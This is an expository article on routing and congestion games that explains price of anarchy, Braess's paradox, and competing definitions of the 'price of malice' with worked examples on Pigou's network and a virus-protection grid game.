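# The price of malice, Stackelberg leaders and altruists in routing games

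## Routing games, equilibrium traffic and the cost of selfish choices

A routing game is a model of traffic on a network whose links slow down as they fill. Each player picks the route to its destination that minimises its own delay, and nobody directs the traffic as a whole. Transport researchers have studied the model since the 1950s, and computer scientists later applied it to data networks and to jobs competing for machines. Researchers already knew that selfish route choice wastes time, and computer scientists set out to calculate how much it can waste in the worst case. The price of malice extends that question to traffic in which some players choose their routes to delay the others. Related research replaces these malicious players with altruists or with a fleet that obeys a central authority.

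### Links, latencies and flows

A network consists of points and one-way links between them. Each link e has a latency function ℓₑ, where ℓₑ(x) is the delay on the link when an amount x of traffic uses it. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, assumes only that latency functions are nonnegative and continuous and never fall as traffic grows. These conditions allow a constant latency, like that of a long road that never clogs.

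A flow is a list of how much traffic takes each route. The load xₑ on a link is the total traffic of all the routes that contain it, and the delay of a route is the sum of the latencies of its links at their current loads. The amount of traffic between each pair of points does not change, so nobody stays at home because the roads are full. The social cost C is the total delay of all players:

C = Σₑ xₑ ℓₑ(xₑ)

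The total delay, C, is the sum over all links of the traffic on each link multiplied by the delay on that link. If the network carries one unit of traffic in total, C is also the average delay.

Routing games can be nonatomic or atomic. In a nonatomic game, the players form a continuum, and each is too small for its choice to affect any load. Cars on a motorway come close to this. An atomic game has finitely many players, each large enough to affect the loads, and each must send all its traffic along a single route.

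In both versions, delay depends on how much traffic shares a link, not on whose traffic it is. Game theorists call any game with this property a congestion game. It consists of a set of resources and, for each player, the subsets that player can choose from, so it doesn't require a road network. Dietrich Braess described the underlying symmetry in a 1968 article, published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005). He observed that each driver delays the others just as much as they delay him, but that this is no longer true when cars share the road with trucks. The symmetry does hold between well-meaning and hostile drivers, provided their vehicles are alike.

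Scheduling is a routing game in which every route is a single link. The network has one starting point, one destination and a separate link for each machine. Each job chooses a machine and therefore a link, the work on the machine is the load, and the latency is the delay at that load. Kumar and Marathe (2001), in *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies*, therefore treat parallel machines and parallel links as the same problem. Theorems about machines do not automatically extend to larger networks, because routes there can partly overlap.

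### Pigou's two links

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest instructive case in 1920. One unit of nonatomic traffic must travel from s to t over two parallel links. The first link has latency 1 whatever its load, and the second has latency equal to its load, x. The second link never takes longer than the first, and it is faster if some traffic stays off it. Every selfish driver therefore uses the second link, so its load reaches 1, everyone suffers a delay of 1, and the social cost is 1.

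This outcome is an equilibrium flow, which much of the literature calls a Wardrop equilibrium or a Nash flow. All routes in use between the same two points have the same delay, and no unused route between them is faster, so no driver can gain by switching.

A planner could do better by splitting the traffic. If an amount y takes the variable link and the rest takes the constant one, the social cost is y² + (1 − y), which is lowest at y = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then need only half the time, and the other half still need 1, so no one is worse off. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. Here it is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3.

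Selfish drivers overuse Pigou's variable link because they ignore the delay they cause others. A link carrying traffic x contributes xℓ(x) to the social cost, so adding traffic raises the social cost at the rate ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), called the link's marginal cost. The first term is the added traffic's own delay, and the second is the extra delay for the traffic already there. On the variable link the marginal cost is 2x, which equals the constant link's marginal cost of 1 exactly at the optimal load of 1/2. More generally, if xℓ(x) is convex on every link, a flow minimizes the social cost exactly when it would be an equilibrium for drivers who treated each link's marginal cost as their own delay. A toll of xℓ′(x), calculated at the optimal load, makes selfish drivers take the marginal cost into account, as an altruist would without the toll.

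### Why all nonatomic equilibria cost the same

Pigou's network has only one equilibrium flow. Larger networks can have many, and one might fear that some are much worse than others. In nonatomic games this cannot happen, and the reason lies in a quantity that selfish drivers minimise without meaning to. For each link, take the area under the latency function between 0 and the current load. The sum of these areas over all links is the potential function:

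Φ = Σₑ ∫ ℓₑ(t) dt, with t running from 0 to xₑ

Suppose a small amount δ of traffic moves from route P to route Q. The areas grow on the links that only Q contains and shrink on those that only P contains, so Φ changes by δ times the amount by which Q's delay exceeds P's. The move lowers Φ exactly when it saves those drivers time, so nobody wants to switch routes at a minimum of Φ. A minimum always exists, because Φ is continuous and the possible flows form a closed and bounded set. Φ is also convex, because latencies never fall as load rises, so every local minimum is global and every equilibrium flow minimizes Φ.

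In Pigou's network the potential is Φ = (1 − y) + y²/2, which keeps falling until all the traffic is on the variable link. The social cost, (1 − y) + y², is lowest at y = 1/2 and rises after that. The formulas differ only by the factor of a half in the y² term, which accounts for all the inefficiency.

Convexity also implies that all equilibria of a nonatomic game with selfish players have the same social cost. Φ has the same minimum value at any two equilibrium flows, so it must also have that value at every mixture of them. Since Φ is a sum of convex areas, this is possible only if each link's latency is constant between its loads in the two flows. The flows may load the links differently, but they produce the same latency on every link, so the delay between any two points is the same and so is the social cost. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, credit the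 result to Beckmann and colleagues, who analysed road traffic in the 1950s.

### A finite number of players

With finitely many players, equilibria of the same routing game can have different total delays. Feige (2024) gives an example in *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy*. Two drivers choose between a link of constant latency 2 and a link whose latency is the number of drivers on it. If both take the variable link, each has a delay of 2 and neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium with a total delay of 4. If they split up, one has a delay of 2 and the other has a delay of 1. This is also an equilibrium, with a total delay of 3, because the slower driver would still have a delay of 2 after joining the faster one.

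A potential function still exists, but it uses the sum ℓₑ(1) + ℓₑ(2) + … up to the number of players on the link instead of the area under the latency function. Whenever one player switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own delay. With finitely many players and routes, a series of improving switches must eventually reach an equilibrium. The convexity argument, however, fails. In Feige's game both equilibria have potential 3, though their social costs differ.

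The gap can be wider. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, built a game for four players on a triangle with corners u, v and w. The links from u to v, from u to w, and between v and w in both directions have latency x, and the links back to u have zero latency. One player travels from u to v, one from u to w, one from v to w and one from w to v. If they all go direct, each has a link to itself and the total delay is 4, which is both an equilibrium and the optimum. If they all go through the third corner instead, the two players who start at u have a delay of 3 each and the other two have a delay of 2 each, for a total of 10. This is also an equilibrium, because no player can reduce its delay by switching alone. The player going from u to v, for instance, would find two others on the direct link and still have a delay of 3. The worst equilibrium therefore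 has two and a half times the total delay of the best one.

These players are all the same size. When sizes differ, an atomic game may have no equilibrium in which each player uses a single route. Roughgarden gives an example with two players, one twice as large as the other. Such an equilibrium always exists when latencies are linear, meaning they have the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative.

### How large the price of anarchy can be

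Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy of a nonatomic routing game with linear latencies is at most 4/3, whatever the size or shape of the network. Pigou's two-link network reaches this bound.

The shortest proof comes from Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. Let xₑ be the equilibrium loads and yₑ the optimal ones. Hold every latency at its equilibrium value. All drivers are then on a fastest route already, so sending them along the optimal routes cannot reduce the total:

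C(x) ≤ Σₑ yₑ ℓₑ(xₑ) = C(y) + Σₑ yₑ (ℓₑ(xₑ) − ℓₑ(yₑ))

For a linear latency, the last term on each link is a·y(x − y), which is at most ax²/4 and so at most a quarter of the link's contribution to C(x). Therefore C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4, which rearranges to C(x) ≤ (4/3)C(y).

Selfish routing does more harm when latencies are steeper. If the variable link in Pigou's network has latency x to the power d, selfish drivers all still use it, and each trip still takes time 1. A planner who diverts a small fraction of them can push the average travel time towards 0 as d grows, so the ratio of selfish to optimal travel time has no upper limit. For polynomials of degree at most 4, which transport engineers commonly use, the worst-case ratio is 2.151. Real networks seem to do better. Correa and colleagues cite computational studies of several realistic road networks in which the largest ratio was 1.15.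 They attribute the difference to the time a trip takes on an empty road, which is usually a sizeable part of the rush-hour time and is unaffected by congestion.

For atomic games with linear latencies and players of equal size, the bound is 5/2, so the four-player triangle is a worst case too. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, obtained the same figure independently of Awerbuch and colleagues. They compare each player's equilibrium delay with its delay if it switched to its optimal route, which would raise the load of each link it newly joins by one. Let nₑ be the number of players on a link in equilibrium and mₑ the number in the optimum. With latencies ℓ(x) = x, summing these comparisons shows that the equilibrium cost is at most Σₑ mₑ(nₑ + 1). For whole numbers, m(n + 1) never exceeds n²/3 + 5m²/3. Two thirds of the equilibrium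 cost is therefore at most five thirds of the optimum, which gives 5/2. The "+1" is the player's own weight, which has no counterpart in the nonatomic proof. When players differ in size, the bound rises to about 2.618.

These figures hold when the social cost is total delay. Some papers instead use the delay of the worst-off player. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that by this measure the price of anarchy of linear atomic games grows as the square root of the number of players, unless all players have the same routes to choose from.

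### Braess's network

Braess's paradox can be shown on a network with four nodes, s, v, w and t. One unit of nonatomic traffic travels from s to t, through either v or w. The links from s to v and from w to t have latency x, where x is the amount of traffic on the link, and the links from v to t and from s to w have latency 1. The traffic splits evenly, so each trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2.

Now a planner adds a shortcut of latency 0 from v to w. The route s–v–w–t consists of the two variable links and the shortcut, and it is never slower than either of the old routes. All the traffic moves onto it, so each variable link has latency 1 and every trip takes 2. A driver who switches back to an old route gains nothing, since each old route now also takes 1 + 1 = 2. The best possible flow ignores the shortcut and has an average travel time of 3/2, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3. The shortcut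 has increased every driver's travel time by a third, and closing it would bring the time back down to 3/2.

Whether Braess's paradox can occur depends on the shape of the network. A series-parallel network can be built from single links by joining two such networks end to end, or side by side between the same two endpoints. Pigou's network is series-parallel, but Braess's network with the shortcut is not, because the shortcut connects the middles of the two routes. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, cite the game theorist Igal Milchtaich's theorem that an undirected network with one origin and one destination can suffer Braess's paradox if and only if it is not series-parallel. Restricting networks to series-parallel ones does not lower the worst-case price of anarchy, which reaches 4/3 on two parallel links.

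### When some of the traffic is not selfish

Every result so far assumes that all players are strictly selfish, and small departures from that assumption can have large effects. Cheng and Jiang connect ten copies of Pigou's network in series. Selfish drivers take the variable link at every stage, and each trip takes 10. If instead each driver takes the constant link at exactly one stage, with the drivers spread evenly over the stages, each variable link carries 9/10 of the traffic. Every trip then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1, while the fastest route available would take 9. When all drivers accept a route about 1 per cent slower than the fastest, their travel time is 9 per cent lower than in the selfish equilibrium.

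A few players may also abandon selfishness entirely while the rest remain selfish, rather than everyone departing from it a little. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) describes what the selfish players then face. If the other traffic puts a load gₑ on each link, the selfish players are in an ordinary routing game with latency ℓₑ(x + gₑ) in place of ℓₑ(x). For any given loads gₑ, the nonatomic theory still applies to them, so they have an equilibrium flow and all their equilibrium flows have the same cost.

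Pigou's network gives a simple example of what happens to selfish drivers when a share α of the traffic stops routing selfishly. If that share takes the constant link, the selfish drivers all use the variable link and have a delay of 1 − α. If it joins them on the variable link, their delay is 1, as before. The share α cannot push their delay above 1, because they can always take the constant link. The total depends on whose delay is counted. With α = 1/2 on the constant link, each selfish driver has a delay of 1/2, but the average over all the traffic is 3/4. Most networks have no constant link to limit the delay in this way, and the drivers in the share α may have aims of their own and may choose their routes before or after the others.

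## What the price of malice measures

The price of malice measures the damage done by traffic that ignores its own delay. To calculate it, researchers must choose what that traffic is trying to do and which two situations to compare. They have made both choices differently, so the term has several meanings, and figures computed under different definitions cannot be compared directly.

### Arbitrary, hostile and obedient players

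In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may fail in any way, including the most damaging. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) uses the term in the same sense. In the paper, an organiser picks a team from candidates who report their own skill, and up to a certain number of them are Byzantine, so the organiser cannot trust their reports.

A malicious player chooses routes that make the selfish players' delay as large as possible, whatever happens to its own. On Pigou's links it takes the variable link, because it can do no harm on the constant one. Since it has an aim, it has a best response, and one can look for an equilibrium in which no selfish player can save time and no malicious player can do more damage. A Byzantine player has no best response, so an analyst can only work out the range of what it might do. A guarantee that holds against every possible behaviour also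 holds against malice, but the converse fails, because a malicious player that reacts only to the routes the others are using now may do less damage than it could with some other choice.

Babaioff and colleagues contrast their malicious players with the faulty ones in a 2002 paper by the economist Kfir Eliaz. In Eliaz's model, up to k players may do anything, and nobody knows who they are or exactly how many. He looked for rules that produce the intended outcome despite them, whereas Babaioff and colleagues wanted to know how much damage hostile players do to a system that already exists.

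The effect of obedient traffic depends on its controller's aim. In Pigou's example, a benevolent controller with half the traffic would send it over the constant link, while a hostile one would send it over the variable link. Babaioff and colleagues assumed that a single malicious player controls all the hostile traffic. Karakostas and Viglas (2003), in *Equilibria for Networks with Malicious Users*, instead assumed a continuum of tiny malicious users who do not coordinate. The two assumptions lead to the same equilibria when latencies are linear, but not always when they are nonlinear.

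The literature uses terms more loosely than these distinctions suggest. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) introduced the price of malice for players they called Byzantine, although those players deliberately maximise the cost to everyone else. Schmid conceded in a footnote to his dissertation, *Dynamics and Cooperation* (2008), that "malicious" is generally the more exact word. *The Price of Malice* (2009), the journal version of the 2006 paper, switched to "malicious", but the original paper's compound terms, such as "Byzantine Nash equilibrium", have stayed in use.

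Schmid leaves the malicious players' own costs out of the social cost, since they could otherwise inflate it just by hurting themselves, and he sees no reason why their losses should matter to the system. The calculations below also count only the delay of players who are not malicious.

### Four delays and the ratios between them

Most of the definitions compare two of four quantities. Suppose a share α of the traffic is malicious. Let D(α) be the average delay of the remaining players when each routes selfishly, in the worst equilibrium if there are several. Let K(α) be their average delay when a single planner routes all of them to minimize that average. Without malice, these become D(0) and K(0), and the price of anarchy is D(0)/K(0).

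Karakostas and Viglas keep the malicious traffic in both situations and compare selfish routing with coordinated routing:

selfish-to-coordinated ratio = D(α)/K(α)

This ratio is a price of anarchy for a network under attack. It measures how much the well-meaning users would gain by coordinating during the attack. Babaioff and colleagues pointed out that it does not show how an equilibrium with malicious users compares with one without them, and they studied that question themselves.

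Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, keep the planner in both situations and change the malice. Their game has two players. One controls a share 1 − α of the traffic and minimises its total delay C, and the other controls the share α and maximises C. The cost of malice compares C at equilibrium with the planner's share of the malice-free optimum, OPT:

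cost of malice = C / ((1 − α) · OPT) = K(α)/K(0)

The factor 1 − α makes the comparison per driver, since the planner no longer routes everyone. If the game has several equilibria, the definition uses the one with the highest C. The measure has a new name to avoid "a third 'price of malice' definition".

For parallel links with linear latencies, they proved that the cost of malice is at most the smaller of 1 + α/2 and 4/3. The planner can achieve the 1 + α/2 bound by taking the routing that would be best without malice and multiplying every load by 1 − α. They borrowed this strategy from research on Stackelberg routing, where a leader routes only part of the traffic and the rest responds selfishly. Their planner instead routes all the well-meaning traffic against an enemy.

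The remaining comparison is between selfish players with malice and selfish players without it, D(α) against D(0). Most people would expect "price of malice" to mean this comparison. The definition that introduced the term is close to it, but also involves the optimum.

### A virus on a grid

Moscibroda and colleagues developed their measure on a game about computer viruses. Each of n computers is a node in a rectangular grid and has links to its immediate neighbours. Each decides whether to install anti-virus software, which costs 1. A virus then starts at one node, chosen uniformly at random, and spreads through every unprotected node it can reach. An infected node loses L, where L is greater than 1. If an unprotected node i belongs to a connected group of kᵢ unprotected nodes, the virus starts in its group with probability kᵢ/n, so its expected cost is

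L · kᵢ/n

A node's expected loss without the software equals the software's price when the group has n/L nodes. In a larger group, any member would do better to install it. Unlike a driver's best choice in a routing game, a node's depends on where the other nodes are as well as how many of them made the same choice.

In a grid of 100 by 100 nodes with L = 100, suppose every node in every second column installs the software. Each column between them is an unprotected group of 100 nodes. Each of those nodes has an expected loss of 100 × 100/10,000 = 1, so none gains by paying 1 for protection. A protected node that went without the software would join at least one unprotected column and have an expected loss above 1. So this is an equilibrium, and it costs every node 1, or 10,000 in total. No equilibrium can cost more, because a node with an expected cost above 1 would install the software.

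A planner could instead protect every fifth row and every fifth column. That takes 3,600 installations and leaves 400 separate squares of 16 nodes, whose expected losses add up to 1,024. The total of 4,624 is less than half the cost of the equilibrium. Selfish nodes do badly because each ignores the protection its software gives to others. In general, Moscibroda and colleagues found that the price of anarchy in this game grows as the cube root of n/L.

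Some number b of the nodes may be malicious, which means they claim to have installed the software but have not. In the example, if one such node is in each of nine neighbouring protected columns, the nine gaps join ten unprotected columns into a single group of 1,009 nodes. Each of the 1,000 selfish nodes in that group then has an expected loss of 10.09 instead of 1. The total for all selfish nodes rises from 10,000 to 19,081, although fewer than one node in a thousand is malicious.

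The selfish nodes in this example remain in danger only because they don't know about it. Moscibroda and colleagues therefore distinguish a node's actual cost from its perceived cost, which is the cost it expects given what it knows about the malicious players. In a Byzantine Nash equilibrium, no selfish player can lower its perceived cost by changing its choice. The social cost, however, is the sum of the actual costs.

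They analysed two versions of what the selfish players know. In the oblivious version, the selfish players assume that everyone else is selfish too. For this case Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*, gives the main bound, where s = n − b is the number of selfish nodes:

price of malice = Θ(1 + b²/L + b³/(sL)) for b < L/2 − 1

The symbol Θ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors. The second term contains a square because b malicious nodes join their neighbours' groups into one about b times as large. The virus is then about b times as likely to start there, and when it does, it infects about b times as many nodes. When L is less than n, the third term is smaller than the second, so the damage becomes serious once b reaches roughly the square root of L, which is ten nodes in the example. For larger b, beyond the range of the formula,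 the price of malice levels off at the order of L.

In the other version, the selfish players know how many malicious players there are but not where they are. Each selfish player i then prepares for the placement that would be worst for itself:

perceived cost of i = max over all placements d of costᵢ(d)

Here Moscibroda and colleagues proved only a lower bound, (√π/48)(1 + bL/(2s)) for b < n/(2L). Its leading constant is about 0.04, so it does not rule out a price of malice below 1. They found that the threat can help by leading more nodes to protect themselves, an effect they called the fear factor.

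### A ratio of two worst cases

To turn these costs into a measure, Moscibroda and colleagues first define a Byzantine price of anarchy, PoB(b). For each game I in some class of games, such as virus games on all grids, take the worst equilibrium with b malicious players and divide its cost by the lowest cost possible without malice. PoB(b) is the largest such ratio in the class, and the price of malice is the factor by which malice raises it:

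PoB(b) = max over I of (cost of the worst equilibrium of I with b malicious players) / OPT(I)

PoM(b) = PoB(b) / PoB(0)

PoB(0) is the ordinary price of anarchy. If the class contains a single game, OPT(I) cancels, and the price of malice is the cost of the worst equilibrium with malice divided by the cost of the worst equilibrium without it. In routing notation, this ratio is D(α)/D(0), provided both costs are averages per selfish player.

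Schmid describes the price of malice as the ratio between what a selfish system achieves with malicious players and what it achieves without them. The formula makes this comparison less directly, and later accounts have had trouble stating it. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory for the security of cryptocurrencies, describes the measure as the worst Byzantine equilibrium divided by the price of anarchy, which would divide a cost by a ratio.

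Babaioff and colleagues object that the maxima in PoB(b) and PoB(0) may come from different games. A class of two games shows the problem. One is Pigou's network, where the price of anarchy is 4/3 and malicious drivers change nothing. The other has two links from origin to destination, each with latency x, and a third route that runs through both links, one after the other. Selfish drivers split evenly over the two links and have a delay of 1/2, which is optimal. A malicious driver takes the long route and slows everybody down. When 30 per cent of the traffic does so, each link carries 0.35 of selfish traffic and 0.3 of malicious traffic, and the selfish drivers' delay rises by 30 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.65. Yet the largest ratio in the class is still Pigou's 4/3, so the price of malice for the class is 1.

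The price of malice for a class can be well below the largest deterioration in a single game, but never above it. In the game with the largest ratio under malice, the ratio without malice is at most PoB(0), so dividing the first ratio by the second gives at least PoM(b). Similarly, PoM(b) can be below 1 only if malice improves the game that was worst without it. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how fragile a particular network is, but much less so for the claim that malice can do great damage.

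Their other objection is that the selfish players are extremely risk averse, since each behaves as if all the malicious players were attacking it personally. On the grid, every selfish node imagines its own worst arrangement of the same b nodes, and these arrangements contradict one another. This is a fair description of the players who know b, but not of the oblivious players, who make the opposite mistake of expecting no attack at all. The bound that grows with b²/L is about the oblivious players. The definition of the price of malice doesn't require either attitude. *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems* (Schmid, 2007) lists risk-neutral and risk-seeking players as alternatives, and either could be used without changing how the ratio is defined.

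Planning for the worst is also a reasonable assumption in some settings. A firm that protects its computers against an unknown intruder doesn't know how likely each attack is, so it can't calculate an expected loss. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński) models genuine users who plan for the worst case when they decide how much to spend on defence.

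The 2006 definition has other advantages. It works for any number of malicious players and for games unrelated to traffic. Multiplying the price of anarchy by the price of malice gives PoB(b), a guarantee relative to the optimum for every game in the class. A designer who does not yet know which network people will build needs such a guarantee. Schmid also suggests that keeping the two factors separate helps a designer choose a response. A designer can respond to a high price of anarchy with taxes or other incentives, but malicious players do not respond to incentives, so if the price of malice is high, the designer should keep them out.

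Dabrowski criticized the evidence more than the definition. He thought the paper gave too little justification for the particular equilibria used in its bounds, and he wanted to see the measure applied to more than one game before drawing general conclusions.

### The price of malice as a rate

Babaioff and colleagues compare a routing game directly with itself. They let a small share ε of its traffic turn malicious, and define the price of malice as the relative increase in selfish delay per unit of malicious share as that share shrinks to zero:

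price of malice = lim (D(ε) − D(0)) / (ε D(0)), as ε → 0

A value of 2 means that selfish drivers lose about 2 per cent when 1 per cent of the traffic turns malicious. A value of 0 means no first-order effect. In the 2006 definition, "no effect" is 1, and a value of 0 would make no sense. A negative value means that the selfish players gain, which is called a windfall of malice.

Malicious drivers replace selfish ones, so the total amount of traffic does not change. On a network with a single link, the price of malice is 0 however steep the latency is, because all drivers must take that link whether or not they are malicious. The price of malice measures the harm from hostile route choices but not from extra vehicles, so it would not be suitable for measuring an attack that floods a network with traffic.

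Selfish drivers in this model know more than the nodes on the virus grid. They respond to the delays that the malicious traffic causes, as commuters might after a few weeks of experience. If the malicious player picks its routes at random, the drivers respond to the expected delays. They do not have to guess where an enemy is or prepare for attacks that could not happen together.

A rate at zero covers only tiny malicious shares, as Babaioff and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a first-order effect. For example, each link in the network with two links and a long route through both could have a constant latency of 1 up to a load of 0.6 and a steeply rising latency above that. With a malicious share α on the long route, each link carries (1 + α)/2. Latency stays at 1 until α exceeds 0.2, so the price of malice is 0. At α = 0.5 each link carries 0.75, and the selfish drivers may face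 much higher latency. The 2006 ratio, computed for this network at α = 0.5, would reflect that increase.

### Malice as a probability

Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, models uncertainty about who is malicious in the way economists usually do. There are finitely many players, and each player u is malicious with a known probability pᵤ and selfish otherwise. Every player has a plan for each case, minimising its expected delay if selfish and maximising the social cost if malicious. Selfish players thus know these probabilities and average over them, which puts them between the oblivious and the risk-averse nodes on the virus grid.

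The social cost is the average expected delay of the players when they are selfish, weighted by the probability that they are:

SC = Σᵤ (1 − pᵤ) · (expected delay of u when selfish) / (n − Δ)

Here Δ, the sum of all the pᵤ, is the expected number of malicious players. Following Moscibroda and colleagues, Gairing defines PoB(Δ) as the largest ratio of SC to the malice-free optimum over all equilibria and all games with the same Δ, and the price of malice as PoB(Δ)/PoB(0). His version resolves the complaint about risk aversion, but the worst cases for PoB(Δ) and PoB(0) can still come from different games.

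Feige's example has two drivers and two links, one with latency 2 and the other with latency equal to the number of drivers on it. It illustrates the formula and a weakness the formula shares with other measures based on the worst equilibrium. Each driver is malicious with probability p. If both drivers always take the variable link, whether selfish or malicious, they are still in equilibrium, and SC is 2. No equilibrium is worse, because the constant link is always available. The optimum averages 3/2, so the ratio is 4/3 for every p, and the price of malice in this game is 1.

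There is also a better equilibrium, in which one driver takes the constant link when selfish and the variable link when malicious, while the other always takes the variable link. Their expected delays when selfish are 2 and 1 + p, which average (3 + p)/2, compared with 3/2 without malice. Malice makes this equilibrium worse, but the worst equilibrium is as bad as before, so the price of malice does not change.

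### Pigou's two links under every definition

Pigou's network is simple enough to compute all these measures by hand. Let a share α of its one unit of traffic be malicious.

*Selfish drivers.* All the malicious traffic takes the variable link and the selfish drivers join it, so the selfish drivers' delay is D(α) = D(0) = 1 for every α below 1, the same as without malice. They choose the variable link whether they expect no malicious drivers or the worst possible placement of them, because either way it seems no slower than the constant link.

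*Coordinated drivers.* Let the planner send an amount y over the variable link and the remaining 1 − α − y over the constant link. With the malicious traffic also on the variable link, the planner's total is

y(y + α) + (1 − α − y)

This is lowest at y = (1 − α)/2, so the planner still splits its drivers evenly. The malicious player cannot improve on its choice either, because only traffic on the variable link can slow anyone down. The two choices are therefore an equilibrium of the game that Chakrabarty and colleagues define. Putting this y into the formula gives a total of (1 − α) − (1 − α)²/4, and dividing by the planner's 1 − α units of traffic gives

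K(α) = (3 + α)/4

Without malice, this is the familiar 3/4. The table compares the resulting measures with those for the network with two links of latency x and a long route through both. On that network, selfish and coordinated drivers make the same choices, and D(α) = K(α) = (1 + α)/2.

| Measure | Formula | Pigou's links | Two links and a long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy without malice | D(0)/K(0) | 4/3 | 1 |
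| Byzantine price of anarchy, Moscibroda and colleagues | D(α)/K(0) | 4/3 | 1 + α |
| Price of malice for this one game, Moscibroda and colleagues | D(α)/D(0) | 1 | 1 + α |
| Price of malice as a rate, Babaioff and colleagues | D′(0)/D(0) | 0 | 1 |
| Selfish-to-coordinated ratio, Karakostas and Viglas | D(α)/K(α) | 4/(3 + α) | 1 |
| Cost of malice, Chakrabarty and colleagues | K(α)/K(0) | 1 + α/3 | 1 + α |

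Gairing's measure requires a finite number of players, but it would match the 2006 ratio if extended to a continuum, because when each of a very large number of drivers independently turns malicious with probability α, the malicious share is practically certain to be α.

On Pigou's links, the rate of 0 and the ratio of 1 both mean that selfish drivers lose nothing when others turn malicious, because a malicious driver takes the same link as the selfish driver it replaced. But the drivers' delay is still a third above the optimum, as the unchanged 4/3 in the table shows. Dabrowski noticed that, for a given Byzantine price of anarchy, a higher ordinary price of anarchy means a lower price of malice. A low price of malice may therefore mean that a network resists attack, or that selfish drivers already cause the delay that malicious drivers would.

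The cost of malice of 1 + α/3 means the planner does lose something. The planner had kept half the traffic off the variable link, and the malicious drivers now use that space. If they make up half the traffic, the average delay of the planner's drivers rises by a sixth, from 3/4 to 7/8. This is within the general bound of 1 + α/2, which allows an increase of a quarter. When the malicious share is small, a steeper variable link brings the cost of malice closer to the bound. If that link has latency Mx, with M at least 1, the cost of malice initially rises at the rate (2M − 1)/(4M − 1), which is 1/3 for M = 1 and approaches 1/2 as M grows. On the network with the long route, the cost of malice is 1 + α and exceeds the bound, which Chakrabarty and colleagues proved only for parallel links.

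The selfish-to-coordinated ratio is the easiest to misread. On Pigou's links it falls from 4/3 without malice to 8/7 when half the traffic is malicious, and it approaches 1 as α approaches 1, but selfish drivers are no better off as it falls. The ratio falls because coordination helps less as malicious drivers fill the link that a planner would have kept clear. Multiplying this ratio by the cost of malice cancels K(α) and leaves D(α)/K(0), which is 4/3 for every α on these links. The total loss therefore stays the same as malice grows, but a planner could prevent less of it.

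## Malicious traffic among many small drivers

In the nonatomic model of Babaioff and colleagues, all traffic has the same origin and destination. One malicious player controls part of it, and selfish drivers make up the rest. Let fₑ be the selfish load on link e and gₑ the malicious load. The total delay of the selfish drivers is then

C(f, g) = Σₑ fₑ ℓₑ(fₑ + gₑ)

At an equilibrium, the selfish flow f must itself be an equilibrium of the induced game, which is the routing game with latencies ℓₑ(x + gₑ). The malicious flow g must be a malicious best response, meaning that no other flow of the same size would make C larger against the same f. Babaioff and colleagues call the malicious player myopic because it takes f as given and ignores how drivers would react to a change in its routes. A malicious player who committed to its routes first would have to consider that reaction.

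The malicious player must send all its traffic, but it would do so anyway. Latencies never fall as load rises, so holding traffic back could only help the selfish drivers. No route may contain a loop, because malicious traffic could otherwise circle indefinitely and raise loads without limit, and there would be no equilibrium.

### How malicious traffic chooses its routes

Suppose the malicious player adds a tiny amount δ of traffic to a route P. The latency of each link on the route rises by δ times its slope, and this extra delay falls on the fₑ selfish drivers who use the link. The damage per unit of added traffic is therefore

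B(P) = Σ fₑ ℓ′ₑ(fₑ + gₑ), summed over the links e of P

In a malicious best response, malicious traffic uses only routes with the largest B(P). Otherwise the malicious player could do more damage by moving a little traffic to a route with a larger B(P). The player therefore favours links that carry many selfish drivers and whose latency rises steeply with traffic. Malicious traffic does no damage on a link if the link's latency is constant or no selfish driver uses it.

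When there is almost no malicious traffic, each term of the sum is fₑℓ′ₑ(fₑ), the part of a link's marginal cost that selfish drivers ignore. A malicious driver takes the route with the largest sum. Babaioff and colleagues proved that if the selfish flow is close enough to the malice-free equilibrium, malicious traffic uses only routes with the largest B(P) at that equilibrium. We can therefore find the routes of a small amount of malicious traffic from the ordinary equilibrium alone. In Pigou's network, for example, B is 1 on the variable link and 0 on the constant link.

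### When malicious traffic changes nothing

Let xₑ be the loads at the malice-free equilibrium, and suppose the malicious flow fits inside them, so that gₑ ≤ xₑ on every link. Let the selfish drivers fill in the rest:

fₑ = xₑ − gₑ

Every link then has the same total load as before, and therefore the same latency. The selfish drivers use only links that carried traffic in the original equilibrium, and any route made up of such links is a fastest route. If a link from u to v carries equilibrium traffic, it lies on some fastest route, so the shortest time from the origin to v equals the shortest time to u plus the link's latency. Adding up these latencies along the whole route gives the shortest time to the destination. No selfish driver can gain by switching, so f is an equilibrium of the induced game. All equilibria of that game have the same cost, so the selfish drivers' delay is the same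 as it was without malice.

A small enough malicious flow always fits within the equilibrium traffic if every link on its routes carries some of that traffic. It can therefore do harm only by using at least one link that selfish drivers leave empty.

On parallel links, the malicious player has no reason to do this. Each route is a single link, and B is 0 on an empty link. B can also be 0 on every link, but then the latencies of the links in use are flat at the equilibrium, so a small shift in traffic has no first-order effect. The price of malice on parallel links, measured as a rate, is therefore 0.

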